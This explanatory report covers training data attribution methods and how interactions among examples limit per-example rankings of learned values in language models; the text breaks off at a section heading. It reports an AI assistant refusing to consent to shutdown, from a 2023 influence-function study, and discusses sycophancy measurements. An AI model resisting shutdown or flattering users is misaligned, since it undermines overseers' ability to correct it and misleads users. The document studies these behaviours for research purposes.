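# Non-additive data influence and the limits of per-example attribution for learned values

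## What per-example attribution measures

Training data attribution estimates how much particular training data contributed to a machine-learning model's behaviour. Most methods take one behaviour of a trained model, such as its answer to a question, and give every training example a number for that behaviour, called an influence score. Sorting the examples by score produces a ranking, but the ranking does not by itself show that the model answers as it does because it learned from the top-ranked examples.

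Researchers developed many attribution methods on narrow behaviours, such as the classification of a single photograph. Interest has since spread to broader behaviours, including those that reflect a language model's values, such as whether it flatters its users or objects to being shut down. What the scores measure determines how far a ranking of single examples can explain such tendencies.

### How a language model learns from examples

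A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, which are millions or billions of adjustable numbers. A training example is one unit of text the model learns from, such as a few hundred tokens of a web page or a question paired with a good answer. The loss on an example measures how badly the model predicted it. The gradient of the loss has one entry per parameter, giving the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter increased slightly. Training consists of many steps, each of which computes the gradient on a small batch of examples and moves the parameters slightly in a direction that lowers the loss. The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes.

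Developers train language models in stages, starting with pretraining on a huge, varied body of text. Midtraining has no standard definition, but *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines it as any phase between pretraining and post-training, usually with more code, mathematics and instructions mixed into general text. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of language models, lists up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, 100 billion of midtraining, and a further 50 or 100 billion to teach the model to handle long documents, all before post-training.

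Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen dataset. LoRA reduces the compute this takes by freezing the original weights and training only a small low-rank addition to them, whose rank sets its size. Fine-tuning is useful for experiments on values because it takes little enough compute that a researcher can repeat it with different data.

### Leaving one example out

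The most direct way to learn what an example contributed is to delete it, train again and compare. The leave-one-out effect of an example z on a behaviour f is

effect of removing z = f(model trained without z) − f(model trained on everything)

where f can be any number that describes the behaviour, such as the loss on a test question.

Measuring the leave-one-out effect of every example in a dataset of a million would take a million retrainings. The effects are also hard to separate from chance, because parameters start from random values and examples arrive in random order, so two runs on identical data produce different models. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (Nguyen, Seo and Oh, 2023) tested whether leave-one-out effects stand out from that noise in small image classifiers, one trained on 150 handwritten digits and another on 500 photographs,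 and found that mostly they did not. When the starting values varied between runs, the average p-value (the probability of seeing an effect at least that large if the example made no difference) was 0.33 for the digits and 0.69 for the photographs. With the starting values fixed and only the batches varying, the averages fell to 0.025 and 0.49. Only rare pairs of training and test images showed a consistent effect. The effect of one web page among trillions of tokens is unlikely to be easier to detect.

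### Influence functions

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought a shortcut from robust statistics to modern machine learning. The method calculates how the best-fitting parameters θ would shift if an example's weight in the training loss changed by a tiny amount ε, instead of deleting the example.

The derivation is short. At the best fit, the gradient of the average training loss is zero. Extra weight on z adds ε∇L(z, θ) to that gradient, so the parameters have to move until the total is zero again. To a first approximation the move is −ε H⁻¹∇L(z, θ), where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Multiplying by the behaviour's own gradient converts the shift in parameters into a shift in behaviour, and dividing by ε leaves the influence function:

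influence of z on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The last factor, the example's gradient, describes how z pulls on the parameters. The inverse Hessian damps that pull in directions where the training loss curves steeply, because there the rest of the data holds the parameters in place. Koh and Liang call this the "resistance" of the other training points. The behaviour's gradient, ∇f, measures how sensitive the behaviour is to the remaining movement. The minus sign appears because training moves the parameters against the gradient of the loss. Deleting one of n examples means setting ε to −1/n, so the predicted leave-one-out effect is the influence times −1/n.

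As a simple example, suppose the model is a single number fitted by least squares to ten measurements whose mean is 5, and one of the measurements is 14. The best fit is the mean. With a loss of half the squared error, the gradient for that measurement is 5 − 14 = −9 and the Hessian is 1. If the behaviour we measure is the fitted number itself, the measurement's influence is 9, and the predicted effect of deleting it is −9/10 = −0.9. The actual effect is −1, because the other nine measurements average 4. The estimate is close, and it improves as the dataset grows.

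The meaning of the sign depends on f. If f is the loss on a test question, a negative influence means that the example is helpful (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025, *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*). If f is the log-probability of an answer, a positive influence means that the example makes the answer more likely.

All this assumes a loss with a single minimum and training that reaches it. Under those conditions the method works well. For a simple classifier of handwritten digits, Koh and Liang found that the predicted effects of retraining closely matched the actual ones. Neural networks meet neither condition, and their Hessian may have no inverse. Practitioners therefore substitute the Gauss-Newton Hessian and add a small constant to its diagonal to make it invertible. The resulting score estimates the effect of a small adjustment near the parameters that training reached,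 not the effect of retraining without the example. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their settings. They blamed approximation error and incomplete convergence, but also the fact that a change in parameters need not correspond to a change in behaviour, which better computation would not fix.

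### Gradient similarity and datamodels

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn, which estimates how much each training example lowered the loss on a test question over a single training run. Each time the run uses an example, the test loss falls by roughly the step size times the dot product of the example's gradient and the test question's gradient. If the gradients point the same way, training on the example also lowered the loss on the question. The score adds these products over every use of the example, or in practice over a few saved checkpoints. In the idealised version, with one example per step and no approximation, the scores of all the examples sum exactly to the total fall in the test loss.

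*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) also compares gradients, but to predict the effect of changing the dataset. It treats the network as linear near its final parameters and compresses each gradient by random projection. It then applies a known leave-one-out formula for logistic regression, averages over several models trained on random subsets, and shrinks the scores, setting small ones to zero.

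A datamodel needs no gradients. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) trained many networks on random subsets of a dataset and recorded how each one behaved on a given test image. They then fitted a linear function that predicts this behaviour by adding a constant and one weight for each training example included. For CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs, they trained 300,000 networks on random halves of the data. Predictions for new random halves had a correlation above 0.99 with the networks' average outputs. This is strong evidence that a simple sum can describe the training of a deep network, at least for image classifiers and random subsets of that size. Fitting datamodels takes a great deal of computation, so Park and colleagues built TRAK to come close to the same accuracy with less than a hundredth as much.

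For all their differences, these methods produce the same kind of object, which is a list with one number per training example. They also treat groups in the same way. Park and colleagues observe that the vast majority of attribution methods are additive, meaning that the importance they assign to a group is the sum of its members' scores:

predicted behaviour after training on a subset = sum of the scores of the examples in it

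Per-example attribution estimates the effect of a group of examples by adding their scores, up to a constant. If example A scores 0.2 and example B scores 0.3, their combined score is 0.5. In a linear datamodel, this additivity is an explicit modeling choice. In influence functions, it follows from the first-order approximation, which keeps the separate effect of each example's weight and drops every term that multiplies two weights together.

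The methods can disagree despite their shared format. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared them on selecting training data, filtering toxic text and tracing facts in language models, and no method was best on every task. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that relying on a single family of methods may give an incomplete view of influence.

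### What counts as a learned value

In this report, a learned value is a stable tendency to favour certain conduct or outcomes, measured on questions unlike the training data. This definition applies whether or not the model has feelings or holds convictions.

A memorised fact, by contrast, can usually be traced to some document. When a model completes the opening line of *Anna Karenina*, that line must have been somewhere in the training data. But *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) cites fact-tracing work in which the most influential examples supported the right answer without stating it.

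For a value, there may be no such document. A model can learn to flatter without ever reading a text that recommends flattery. *Assert, don't describe* (2026) reports that evaluative, moralising prose shifted a model's reasoning about animal welfare more than concrete sensory descriptions of the same scenarios did. The effect came from a style of writing, which many texts can share.

Researchers cannot observe a model's values directly, so they measure its behaviour instead. They write questions that are not in the training data, collect the model's answers, have a person or another language model judge each one, and report how often the tendency being studied appears. The result depends on the questions and on how the tendency is defined. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tracks sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, through successive stages of training. In the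 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the stage that trains on preferred and rejected answers raised one measure of sycophancy, validation, from 84.1 to 89.3 but lowered another, framing, from 90.1 to 81.6 on the same set of questions. Researchers who want to attribute sycophancy to training data therefore have to specify which measure they mean.

Influence functions, TracIn and TRAK all need the gradient of the measured behaviour. If the measure is the share of sampled answers judged to show a value, that gradient is not directly available, because sampling and judging come between the parameters and the result. Researchers usually use the log-probability of one particular answer instead. The resulting scores apply to that answer and may not hold for the tendency behind it. A datamodel could predict the share itself, but fitting it would take a great many training runs.

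### The 2023 study of an assistant that refused shutdown

The best-known attempt to trace something like a value to training data came from the AI company Anthropic. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) computed influence for language models of up to 52 billion parameters, up from 300 million in earlier work. They wanted to know, for example, whether a model's plea not to be shut down is stitched together from training passages or draws on a detailed model of the world. The plea alone is consistent with either explanation, but they reasoned that the most influential training texts could help distinguish them.

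In one test case, a person tells an AI assistant that the experiment is over and asks for its consent to being shut down. The assistant declines, saying that it enjoys living and learning and would like to continue. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential sequences only shared words with this reply. One concerned Anglican bishops in the American colonies, and another a government with "no right to continue existing". For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential sequence was a science-fiction scene in which a computer named Hal pleads with its crew to stay. Another was about a man close to death in a desert. Grosse and colleagues concluded that the assistant was imitating, at a high level of abstraction, characters who want to live.

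They also found that the highest influence scores followed a power law, in which a few values are far larger than the rest. In a 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1 percent of sequences held between 12 and 52 percent of all positive influence, depending on the query. (They call this a crude measure because it leaves out sequences with negative influence.) Yet the individual scores were small. A score of 1 would mean that adding one copy of a sequence multiplies the probability of the whole answer by about 2.7. Scores above 0.1, an increase of roughly 10 percent, were rare, and none of the eight queries they plotted had a score above 1. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), a summary for general readers, describes the influence as "still diffuse". Influence can be both concentrated in the top 1 percent and diffuse, because 1 percent of a scan of five million sequences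 is still fifty thousand sequences.

By contrast, the top sequences for six famous memorised quotations always contained the exact words. Even so, the best match for the *Anna Karenina* line scored only 0.009, perhaps because the line appears in so many places that no single copy matters much.

The Hal passage is easy to overinterpret, because the assistant that refused was a fine-tuned model, while the influence scores came from smaller models that had only been pretrained. Grosse and colleagues note that the scores bear on how such a reply entered the model's initial repertoire, not on why the finished assistant chose it. They tested the accuracy of their scores against the local adjustment that influence functions approximate, because retraining would have taken too much compute. The study therefore offers a plausible account of where the reply came from, but no evidence that the assistant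 would have consented if the top-ranked stories had been missing.

### Five ways a ranking can mislead

Interaction, diffuseness, order, dataset composition and training procedure can each make a ranking of examples a poor guide to a learned value. Only interaction is non-additivity in the strict sense. The other four can do so even when every group's effect equals the sum of its members' effects.

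Training examples interact when the effect of one depends on which others are present. Garima and colleagues give the simplest case, a dataset that contains copies or near copies of a text. Deleting one copy is likely to change nothing, so each has a leave-one-out effect of about zero. The copies together still matter a good deal, so adding up their individual effects underestimates their combined effect.

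When influence is diffuse, the sum of per-example scores can be exactly right. Suppose a million examples each raise the rate of flattering answers by a hundred-thousandth of a percentage point. Together they raise it by ten points, but the hundred highest-ranked examples account for only a thousandth of a point. A removal test, which deletes the highest-ranked examples and retrains, would show almost no change. A method that rounds small scores down to zero, as TRAK does, could miss the effect altogether.

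Training on the same examples in a different order can produce a different model. A linear datamodel records whether an example was present but not when it appeared. TracIn's checkpoint version also ignores the order of a particular run. Garima and colleagues count this as an advantage because the order will change in the next run anyway. That is reasonable if order is only noise, but less reasonable if developers choose the order, as they do when they place midtraining after pretraining.

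Dataset composition covers properties of the data as a whole, such as the share of stories about hostile machines, or whether every sample reply sounds like the same character. Matlin and colleagues point out that removing a document, changing its weight slightly and replacing the whole mixture are different interventions, and that an estimate for one does not support conclusions about another. An influence function gives the slope at the mixture that the developers used. A very different mixture may lie far outside the range where that slope holds, in which case interactions between examples also matter. But even when influence is perfectly additive, a list of per-example scores can fail to show what the examples have in common. This matters for results such as emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow harmful data leads to broadly harmful behaviour.

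The training procedure is the hardest of the five to see in a ranking, because the scores take it as given. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) make this assumption explicit in *MAGIC*. They treat the architecture, the optimizer and every other setting as part of a fixed learning algorithm, and study how its output varies with the weights on the data. Many models can fit the same data equally well, and the procedure helps determine which one training finds. If training on the same dataset produced a cautious model with one optimizer and a reckless model with another, each model would have its own ranking, but neither ranking would explain why the models differ.

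## Why the effect of a group can differ from the sum of its members

Additivity is a claim about how a model would behave under many different training sets. Suppose the data consist of d units, each a single example or a group of documents. For any subset S of the units, let v(S) measure the behaviour of a model trained on S, such as the percentage of its answers that flatter the user, averaged over enough training runs to remove chance variation. The function v has one value for each subset, so it has 2^d values in all, which is more than a billion for thirty units.

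### The multilinear expansion

Every function of this kind has a standard expansion. Let z₁ equal 1 if unit 1 is in the training set and 0 if it is not, and likewise for the other units. Then

v = c₀ + (c₁z₁ + c₂z₂ + …) + (c₁₂z₁z₂ + c₁₃z₁z₃ + …) + (c₁₂₃z₁z₂z₃ + …) + …

The constant c₀ is the behaviour when none of the units are present, and c₁ is what unit 1 adds on its own. The coefficient of a pair is what the two units add together beyond what each adds alone:

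c₁₂ = v(1 and 2) − v(1) − v(2) + v(neither)

A triple's coefficient captures what its single and pair terms leave unexplained, and the series continues up to one term that contains all d units. Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* that every v has exactly one such expansion. The expansion has as many coefficients as v has values, so it requires no assumptions about how training works.

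Influence is additive when only the constant and the single terms are non-zero. Adding unit 1 then changes v by c₁ whatever else is in the data. Linear datamodels have this form, and so does the sum of any fixed list of influence scores. Heidari and colleagues point out that the restriction comes from reusing one list for different subsets. Scores recomputed after each change to the data can reflect some interactions.

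### Redundancy

Suppose that examples A and A′ are copies of each other. Either one raises v by 10, and the second copy adds nothing. A third example, B, raises v by 3 regardless of the others. Writing a, a′ and b for their presence,

v = 10·(A or A′) + 3·B = 10a + 10a′ − 10aa′ + 3b

With all three examples, v is 13. Removing some of them has these effects:

| Removed | v afterwards | Drop in v |
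|---|---|---|
| A | 13 | 0 |
| A′ | 13 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 3 |
| A and B | 10 | 3 |
| A′ and B | 10 | 3 |
| A and A′ | 3 | 10 |

The leave-one-out effects of A, A′ and B, measured as drops, are 0, 0 and 3. B is the best single example to remove, but the best pair is A and A′. No ranking can be right about both, because its top two examples always include its top one. Ranking by leave-one-out effects puts B first, which gives the right single example but the wrong pair. The Shapley values, explained below, are 5, 5 and 3, so ranking by them gives the right pair but the wrong single example.

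The problem gets worse with more copies. Guu, Webson and colleagues (2023) observe in *Simfluence* that influence functions split credit evenly among redundant examples. A hundred examples that teach an essential fact can therefore all rank below one example that teaches something minor that no other example teaches. The problem also arises when the examples are not exact copies. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) works through a small classification problem in which the points form clusters. Removing one point from a cluster of two or more does not move the decision boundary, so only the point that is alone in its cluster has a non-zero leave-one-out effect.

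The training data behind a learned value is plausibly redundant. If a model picks up a moralising tone from a style that thousands of texts share, removing a few of those texts may make little difference, and each will have a leave-one-out effect near zero. The effects would also be near zero if influence were additive but spread thinly across many texts, so individual effects alone cannot distinguish redundancy from additive influence.

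### Complementarity

Now suppose that one document says that an assistant named Vesta never flatters anyone, and another tells the model that it is Vesta. Neither document changes the model's behaviour alone, but together they change it by 10:

v = 10·A·B = 10ab

Suppose two documents produce an effect of 10 only when both are in the training data. Removing either one eliminates the whole effect, so each has a leave-one-out effect of 10. These sum to 20, but removing both documents also loses only 10, so the sum is too high. If we instead start with neither document, adding either one alone has an effect of 0, while adding both has an effect of 10, so the sum is too low.

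When v has no terms beyond pairs, a single formula covers both kinds of interaction:

drop from removing both = drop from removing A + drop from removing B − c_AB

The redundant pair has a coefficient of −10, so the formula gives 0 + 0 + 10 = 10. The complementary pair has a coefficient of +10, so it gives 10 + 10 − 10 = 10. A large dataset probably contains pairs of both kinds, and their errors can cancel in a sum. A correct total for a large group is therefore weak evidence that its members do not interact.

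### Where interactions come from

The examples above are all-or-nothing, but interactions also arise in the simplest smooth model. In the earlier example of ten measurements, removing a 14 lowered the mean from 5 to 4. If two of the ten are 14, removing both lowers the mean to 2.75, a drop of 2.25 rather than the 2 we would get by adding their individual effects. The second removal has more effect because the mean is then taken over fewer measurements.

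Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, derive the general rule for linear regression. It depends on an example's leverage h, which measures how far the fitted value at that point moves when its own measurement changes. If the data contain c copies of an example, then removing them all has

c(1 − h) / (1 − ch)

times the effect of removing one. In a mean of ten measurements h is 0.1, so for two copies the ratio is 1.8/0.8 = 2.25, as above. The ratio always exceeds c, and it grows without limit as h approaches 1/c. Hu and colleagues call this amplification. They also describe cancellation, in which removing a group has less effect than removing some of its members, because the other removals push the fit back.

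Influence functions miss all this because they keep only first-order terms. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, restore part of what is missing with a score for each pair of examples:

κ(A, B) = u_Aᵀ H_f u_B

Here u_A is the inverse Hessian times A's gradient, which is proportional to the shift in parameters that removing A would cause. H_f is the matrix of second derivatives of the behaviour. When the behaviour is a loss, the score is typically positive if the two examples affect that loss in similar ways. For a simple two-class classifier, Heo and colleagues show that the sign for similar inputs depends on their labels. Such inputs are redundant if they share a label and complementary if they don't, because inputs with different labels together fix where the boundary between the classes runs.

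This correction still adds up the parameter shifts of the separate examples, so it cannot account for the amplification in the mean of ten measurements. The behaviour there is the fitted number, so its second derivative with respect to that number is zero, and so is the new term. Heo and colleagues chose not to correct the shifts because in neural networks the best-fitting parameters need not change smoothly as the weights on examples change.

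### What Shapley and Banzhaf values average over

A leave-one-out effect measures what an example adds to only one set of other examples, the rest of the full dataset. Scores from cooperative game theory average an example's effect over many such sets. Lloyd Shapley introduced the best known of these scores, the Shapley value, in 1951 to divide a coalition's gains among its members, and *Data Shapley* (2019) applied it to training data.

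An example's Shapley value is the average change in v when that example is added to the training set, taken over all possible orders of adding the examples one at a time. In the redundancy example, A is added before A′ in half the orders and raises v by 10. In the other half it adds nothing, so its Shapley value is 5. The Shapley values of all the examples always sum to the total change in v, here 5 + 5 + 3 = 13.

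The Banzhaf value averages an example's contribution over all subsets of the other examples, giving each subset equal weight. A's value is again 5. With three copies, each has a Shapley value of 10/3 but a Banzhaf value of 2.5, because both other copies are absent in a quarter of the subsets. With twenty copies, the values are 0.5 and about 0.00002.

Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, favour the Banzhaf value for a different reason, its stability. They trained an image classifier repeatedly with different random seeds and found that the rankings of examples barely agreed between runs, with an average rank correlation of about 0.001 for leave-one-out effects and 0.038 for Shapley values. They prove that, within a broad family of scores that includes all three, the Banzhaf value tolerates the most noise in v before two clearly different examples can swap places. This makes its ranking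 more reproducible, but the ranking can still hide interactions between examples.

One curve shows how the three scores are related. Let g(t) be the average change that an example makes when each other example is present with probability t. Heidari and colleagues show that the leave-one-out effect is the curve's value at t = 1, the Banzhaf value is its value at t = ½, and the Shapley value is the area under it between 0 and 1. Here are the curves for three different situations:

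| Example A | g(t) | Leave-one-out | Banzhaf | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant with A′ | 10(1 − t) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Additive, worth 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Complementary with B | 10t | 10 | 5 | 5 |

The first and third examples have the same Shapley and Banzhaf values, even though removing the first would make no noticeable difference and removing the third would destroy the effect.

Each score is a weighted sum of the coefficients of all the terms in the multilinear expansion that contain the example. Leave-one-out counts every term in full, Shapley divides each term equally among its members, and Banzhaf halves it once for every member beyond the first. The redundant A has a single term of 10 and a pair term of −10, so Shapley and Banzhaf both give 10 − 5 = 5. The interaction is still a separate term in v, but the score merges it with the example's own contribution. The weights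 of a linear datamodel are similar averages. If each training run includes each example independently with probability 1/2, the best least-squares fit gives every example its Banzhaf value as its weight.

*Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses two hypothetical cases to show that Shapley values can be identical even when the data combine differently. In both cases, three people hold data, and the value of any combination is the accuracy of a model trained on it. In the first, each person's data add one third. In the second, persons 1 and 2 hold the same data, worth two thirds, and person 3's data add the remaining third. Everyone's Shapley value is one third in both cases. In the first case, combining the data of persons 1 and 3 gives the same accuracy as combining those of persons 1 and 2. In the second, it gives higher accuracy, because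 person 2's data duplicate person 1's.

Wang and colleagues prove that if v could be any function, no rule that uses only Shapley values is guaranteed to compare two datasets more reliably than guessing. The result extends to leave-one-out effects and Banzhaf values. This is a worst case, and v is not arbitrary in real training. They also prove that Shapley values select the best data under some conditions. For example, if the data mixes clean and mislabelled examples, and swapping a mislabelled example for a clean one never hurts, ranking by Shapley value puts the clean examples first.

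Another favourable case is a v that depends only on a total. Suppose each example contributes some number of points, and accuracy rises with the total but levels off. Influence is then not additive, since an example adds less when the total is already high, but ranking examples by their points still identifies the best group of any size. The serious problem for rankings is an interaction that depends on which particular examples occur together, as with A and A′. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) tries to extend the favourable cases by splitting accuracy into simpler functions for which Shapley values are informative.

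### Interactions among many examples

The interaction degree of v is the number of units in the largest term with a non-zero coefficient. An additive function has degree one at most, and the two worked examples have degree two. Tasks that require reasoning can have a much higher degree. Suppose that a model can answer a question only if it has learned k separate facts, each from a different document. Then

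v = z₁ · z₂ · … · z_k

which is a single term of degree k.

Heidari and colleagues prove a general version of this for a test with many questions. Here v is the average accuracy, and the model answers a question correctly exactly when its training set includes every unit the question requires. The interaction degree then equals the largest number of units that any one question requires, because each question contributes one product with a positive coefficient and no other term can cancel the longest product. A datamodel with only single and pair terms therefore cannot represent a question that requires three units, however many training runs researchers use to fit it.

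Redundancy also raises the degree. If any one of m copies is enough to produce the whole effect, then

v = 10 − 10(1 − z₁)(1 − z₂)…(1 − z_m)

which has degree m. Multiplying out the brackets for 100 copies gives more than 10³⁰ terms, but the formula above fits on one line. Heidari and colleagues use tensor rank to make this kind of compactness precise. A tensor is a table with any number of axes. The values of v fill a tensor with d axes, one per unit, each with a position for "present" and another for "absent". Its CP rank is the smallest number of products that add up to v, where each product has one factor per unit and each factor depends only on whether that unit is present. The question that needs k facts has rank one. The hundred copies have rank two, despite a degree of 100.

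Describing a function of d units with rank R takes at most 2dR numbers rather than 2^d. For the test with many questions, the rank never exceeds the number of questions, no matter how many facts each question needs. A question that needs two facts, each available from three interchangeable sources, has degree six but only rank four. With 24 units in total, 192 numbers are therefore enough to describe almost 17 million possible outcomes.

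High-degree interactions may therefore be learnable from a realistic number of training runs if they have a compact structure. Heidari and colleagues built datamodels on this principle, and on a reasoning task of this kind, they predicted the effects of unseen subsets far better than linear datamodels did. But Heidari and colleagues caution that the gains depend on the task's structure and the chosen rank. Their theorem also assumes that a model either has a fact or lacks it. A value such as a dislike of flattery may come in degrees, and nobody has shown that the interactions behind it have low rank.

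### Finding the most influential set

To learn which data a behaviour depends on, researchers may need to find the set of k examples whose removal would change it most. If influence were additive, these would be the k examples with the highest scores. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, note that additive methods are appealing partly because one list of scores works for every k. When influence is not additive, the only general method is to search through the possible sets. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, estimate that checking every set of 10 among 100 data points would take about 200 days at one microsecond per set. Sets of 11 would take about four and a half years.

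The usual shortcut is greedy selection, which in its one-pass form scores every example against the full dataset and takes the top k. Hu and colleagues prove that this can fail even in linear regression. Influence functions underestimate the effect of high-leverage examples, so the selection can be wrong even when k is 1. Using exact leave-one-out effects removes that error, but amplification and cancellation among examples can still lead to the wrong set.

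An adaptive version removes the top example, refits the model, scores the remaining examples again and repeats. Hu and colleagues prove that this finds the best pair in their cancellation case if the most influential single example belongs to that pair. In their experiments, it beat the one-pass method at every set size for a linear regression, a simple classifier and a small neural network. But it cannot undo a bad first choice. In the redundancy example, it would remove B first. A and A′ would still have no effect individually, so it would stop at a drop of 3, even though removing A and A′ together would give a drop of 10.

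The same failure occurs with ordinary regression data. Konrad and Kuschnig give an example with five points and a sloping line. The adaptive method first removes the point with the largest individual effect on the slope. But the best set of three to remove is the three leftmost points, which do not include that one. Removing all three makes the line flat, although each has a smaller effect alone than the point the method removes first.

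Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024) judged adaptive greedy selection more favourably in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*. They asked whether removing less than 1 percent of the data could reverse the sign of a regression result. In one microcredit trial, dropping 15 of more than 16,500 households produced a statistically significant result of the opposite sign. Additive methods missed some such sets because one outlier can mask the effect of another. Only the adaptive greedy method failed none of their tests. This finding is compatible with that of Hu and colleagues, who required the best possible set, because Huang and colleagues needed only some small set that reversed the result. For a language model, the larger obstacle is having to refit the model after every removal.

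In one special case, an exact and fast solution exists. Konrad and Kuschnig study the slope in a regression with a single explanatory variable, after adjusting for any others. The effect of removing a set S is a ratio:

effect of removing S = (sum of w over S) / (total of c − sum of c over S)

Each example has a weight w, which reflects how strongly it pulls on the slope, and a value c, which reflects how strongly it keeps the slope from moving. The effect of removing a set of examples is a ratio. Its numerator and denominator are each additive, but the ratio is not. The algorithm starts with an estimate η of the largest achievable effect, scores each example as w + ηc, and selects the k examples with the highest scores. The effect of removing that set becomes the next estimate. The algorithm repeats these steps until the set stops changing, and the result is provably the best set of size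 k. A ranking therefore solves the problem for each k, but different values of k can require different rankings.

How well greedy selection works also depends on whether researchers are removing data or adding them. Starting from nothing in the redundancy example, a greedy method first adds A or A′, for a gain of 10, and then B, for a gain of 3, which gives the best pair. In general, if adding data never lowers v and every example adds less as the training set grows (a property called submodularity), greedy addition reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the best possible result.

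Removal has no such guarantee, and Hu and colleagues argue that its effects are unlikely to be submodular. Tailor and colleagues therefore measured how much uncertainty training on a set alone would resolve, instead of how much removing the set would create. This measure is submodular, so the guarantee applies, but it captures only how much a set informs the model's output, not in which direction. For a value such as honesty, examples could score high whether they made the model more honest or less.

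When the data are redundant, greedy addition can do much better than taking the highest scores. Bai and Zhi (2026), in *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?*, analyse data that form r equally large clusters of interchangeable examples. Every example then has the same score, so taking the top k amounts to a random draw. In a large dataset, the draw covers on average

r(1 − (1 − 1/r)^k)

clusters. With ten clusters and ten picks, that is about 6.5, while a greedy method that accounts for its earlier picks covers all ten. In an experiment with these numbers, Bai and Zhi found that selection by Shapley value covered 6.0 clusters and greedy selection 9.7. Heo and colleagues used their pairwise term in a similar way to choose fine-tuning data for Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Their method outperformed earlier ones on five of seven tasks, in a setting where selection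 by ordinary influence scores did worse than random selection.

The advantage disappears when examples are complementary. If v = 10ab + c, greedy addition starts with C, because neither A nor B adds anything alone. If it can choose only two examples, it ends with v = 1, whereas choosing A and B would give 10. Bai and Zhi also report that their approach fails when the model's internal representation does not separate the relevant groups, because the method then cannot identify which examples are interchangeable.

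The standard test of attribution methods can miss such interactions. The linear datamodeling score, which Park and colleagues introduced with TRAK, measures how well sums of scores predict the behaviour of models trained on random subsets. Hu and colleagues ask whether a high result shows good attribution or only a fit to the additive assumption. Random subsets also rarely expose redundancy. If twenty examples can substitute for one another, a random half of a large dataset leaves out all twenty only about once in a million draws. Scores could therefore predict the behaviour of models trained on random halves almost perfectly, as the linear datamodels for CIFAR-10 did, and still badly mispredict the effect of deliberately removing all twenty.

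## How far real training departs from additivity

Training examples can in principle interact in any pattern, so how much the interactions matter has to be measured. Researchers usually add up the scores of a group of examples and compare the total with the effect of retraining without the group. A sum can rank groups correctly while badly misestimating the size of their effects, so most studies report a rank correlation, which is 1 when the predicted and actual orders agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. Some also report a measure of absolute error.

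### Large groups in simple models

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) ran an early and broad test in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*. They trained logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on five datasets covering spam, hospital readmissions, medical text and images. For each dataset they built 1,700 groups, each with 0.25 to 25 percent of the training data, and retrained without each group. To try to make influence functions fail, they built many groups from similar examples, or from examples that all strongly influenced the same test point.

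Summed influence still ranked the groups well, with correlations between 0.89 and 0.99, but the predicted effects were usually too small, often by a wide margin, except for groups whose removal lowers the test loss. Naturally occurring groups gave similar results. In a dataset of sentence pairs written by crowdworkers, each worker's summed influence correlated with the effect of removing that worker's examples at 0.77 to 0.86, depending on the genre of text.

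The reason for the underestimate is that an influence function divides the group's pull on the parameters by the curvature of the full training loss. Once the group is gone, only the remaining data hold the parameters in place. A Newton step corrects for this:

influence estimate of the shift = H(all data)⁻¹ × (sum of the group's gradients)

Newton estimate of the shift = H(remaining data)⁻¹ × (sum of the group's gradients)

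Here H is the Hessian of the summed loss. In the earlier example, ten measurements have a mean of 5, and two of them are 14. The gradients of those two add up to −18. The influence estimate divides this by 10 and predicts that removing both lowers the mean by 1.8. The Newton estimate divides by 8 and gives 2.25, the actual drop. The Newton estimate also came close to the actual effect in most settings in the experiments, so the outdated curvature accounts for most of the influence estimate's error. The Newton estimate is not additive, because the curvature of the remaining data depends on the whole group removed.

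If the correction multiplied every group's effect by the same factor, the ranking would survive untouched. But the factor can vary a great deal. For c copies of one example with leverage h, it is 1/(1 − ch), which is large when few other examples constrain the model in the same direction. Suppose that a model fits two separate means, one to 100 measurements and one to 6, and that the behaviour is their sum. We compare two groups of five:

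- Five of the 100 measurements each lie 20 above their mean. The predicted drop from removing them is 1.0 and the actual drop is 1.05.
- Five of the 6 measurements each lie 0.6 above their mean. The predicted drop is 0.5 and the actual drop is 3.0.

Summed influence ranks these groups in the wrong order. With several parameters the error can be worse, because removing a group can also change the direction in which the parameters move. Koh and colleagues constructed synthetic data in which the predicted effect and the Newton estimate had opposite signs. They proved that a strong penalty on large parameters limits such errors, but the penalties in their experiments were much too weak for the proof to explain the correlations they saw. They left open why the predictions work so well on real datasets, and whether they would for neural networks.

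Some data about values plausibly resembles the case with 6 measurements. If only a small part of a dataset bears on how a model should respond to, say, a threat of shutdown, then removing most of that part leaves little data to constrain the model's response, and summed influence would underestimate the effect of removing it.

### The share that a linear datamodel misses

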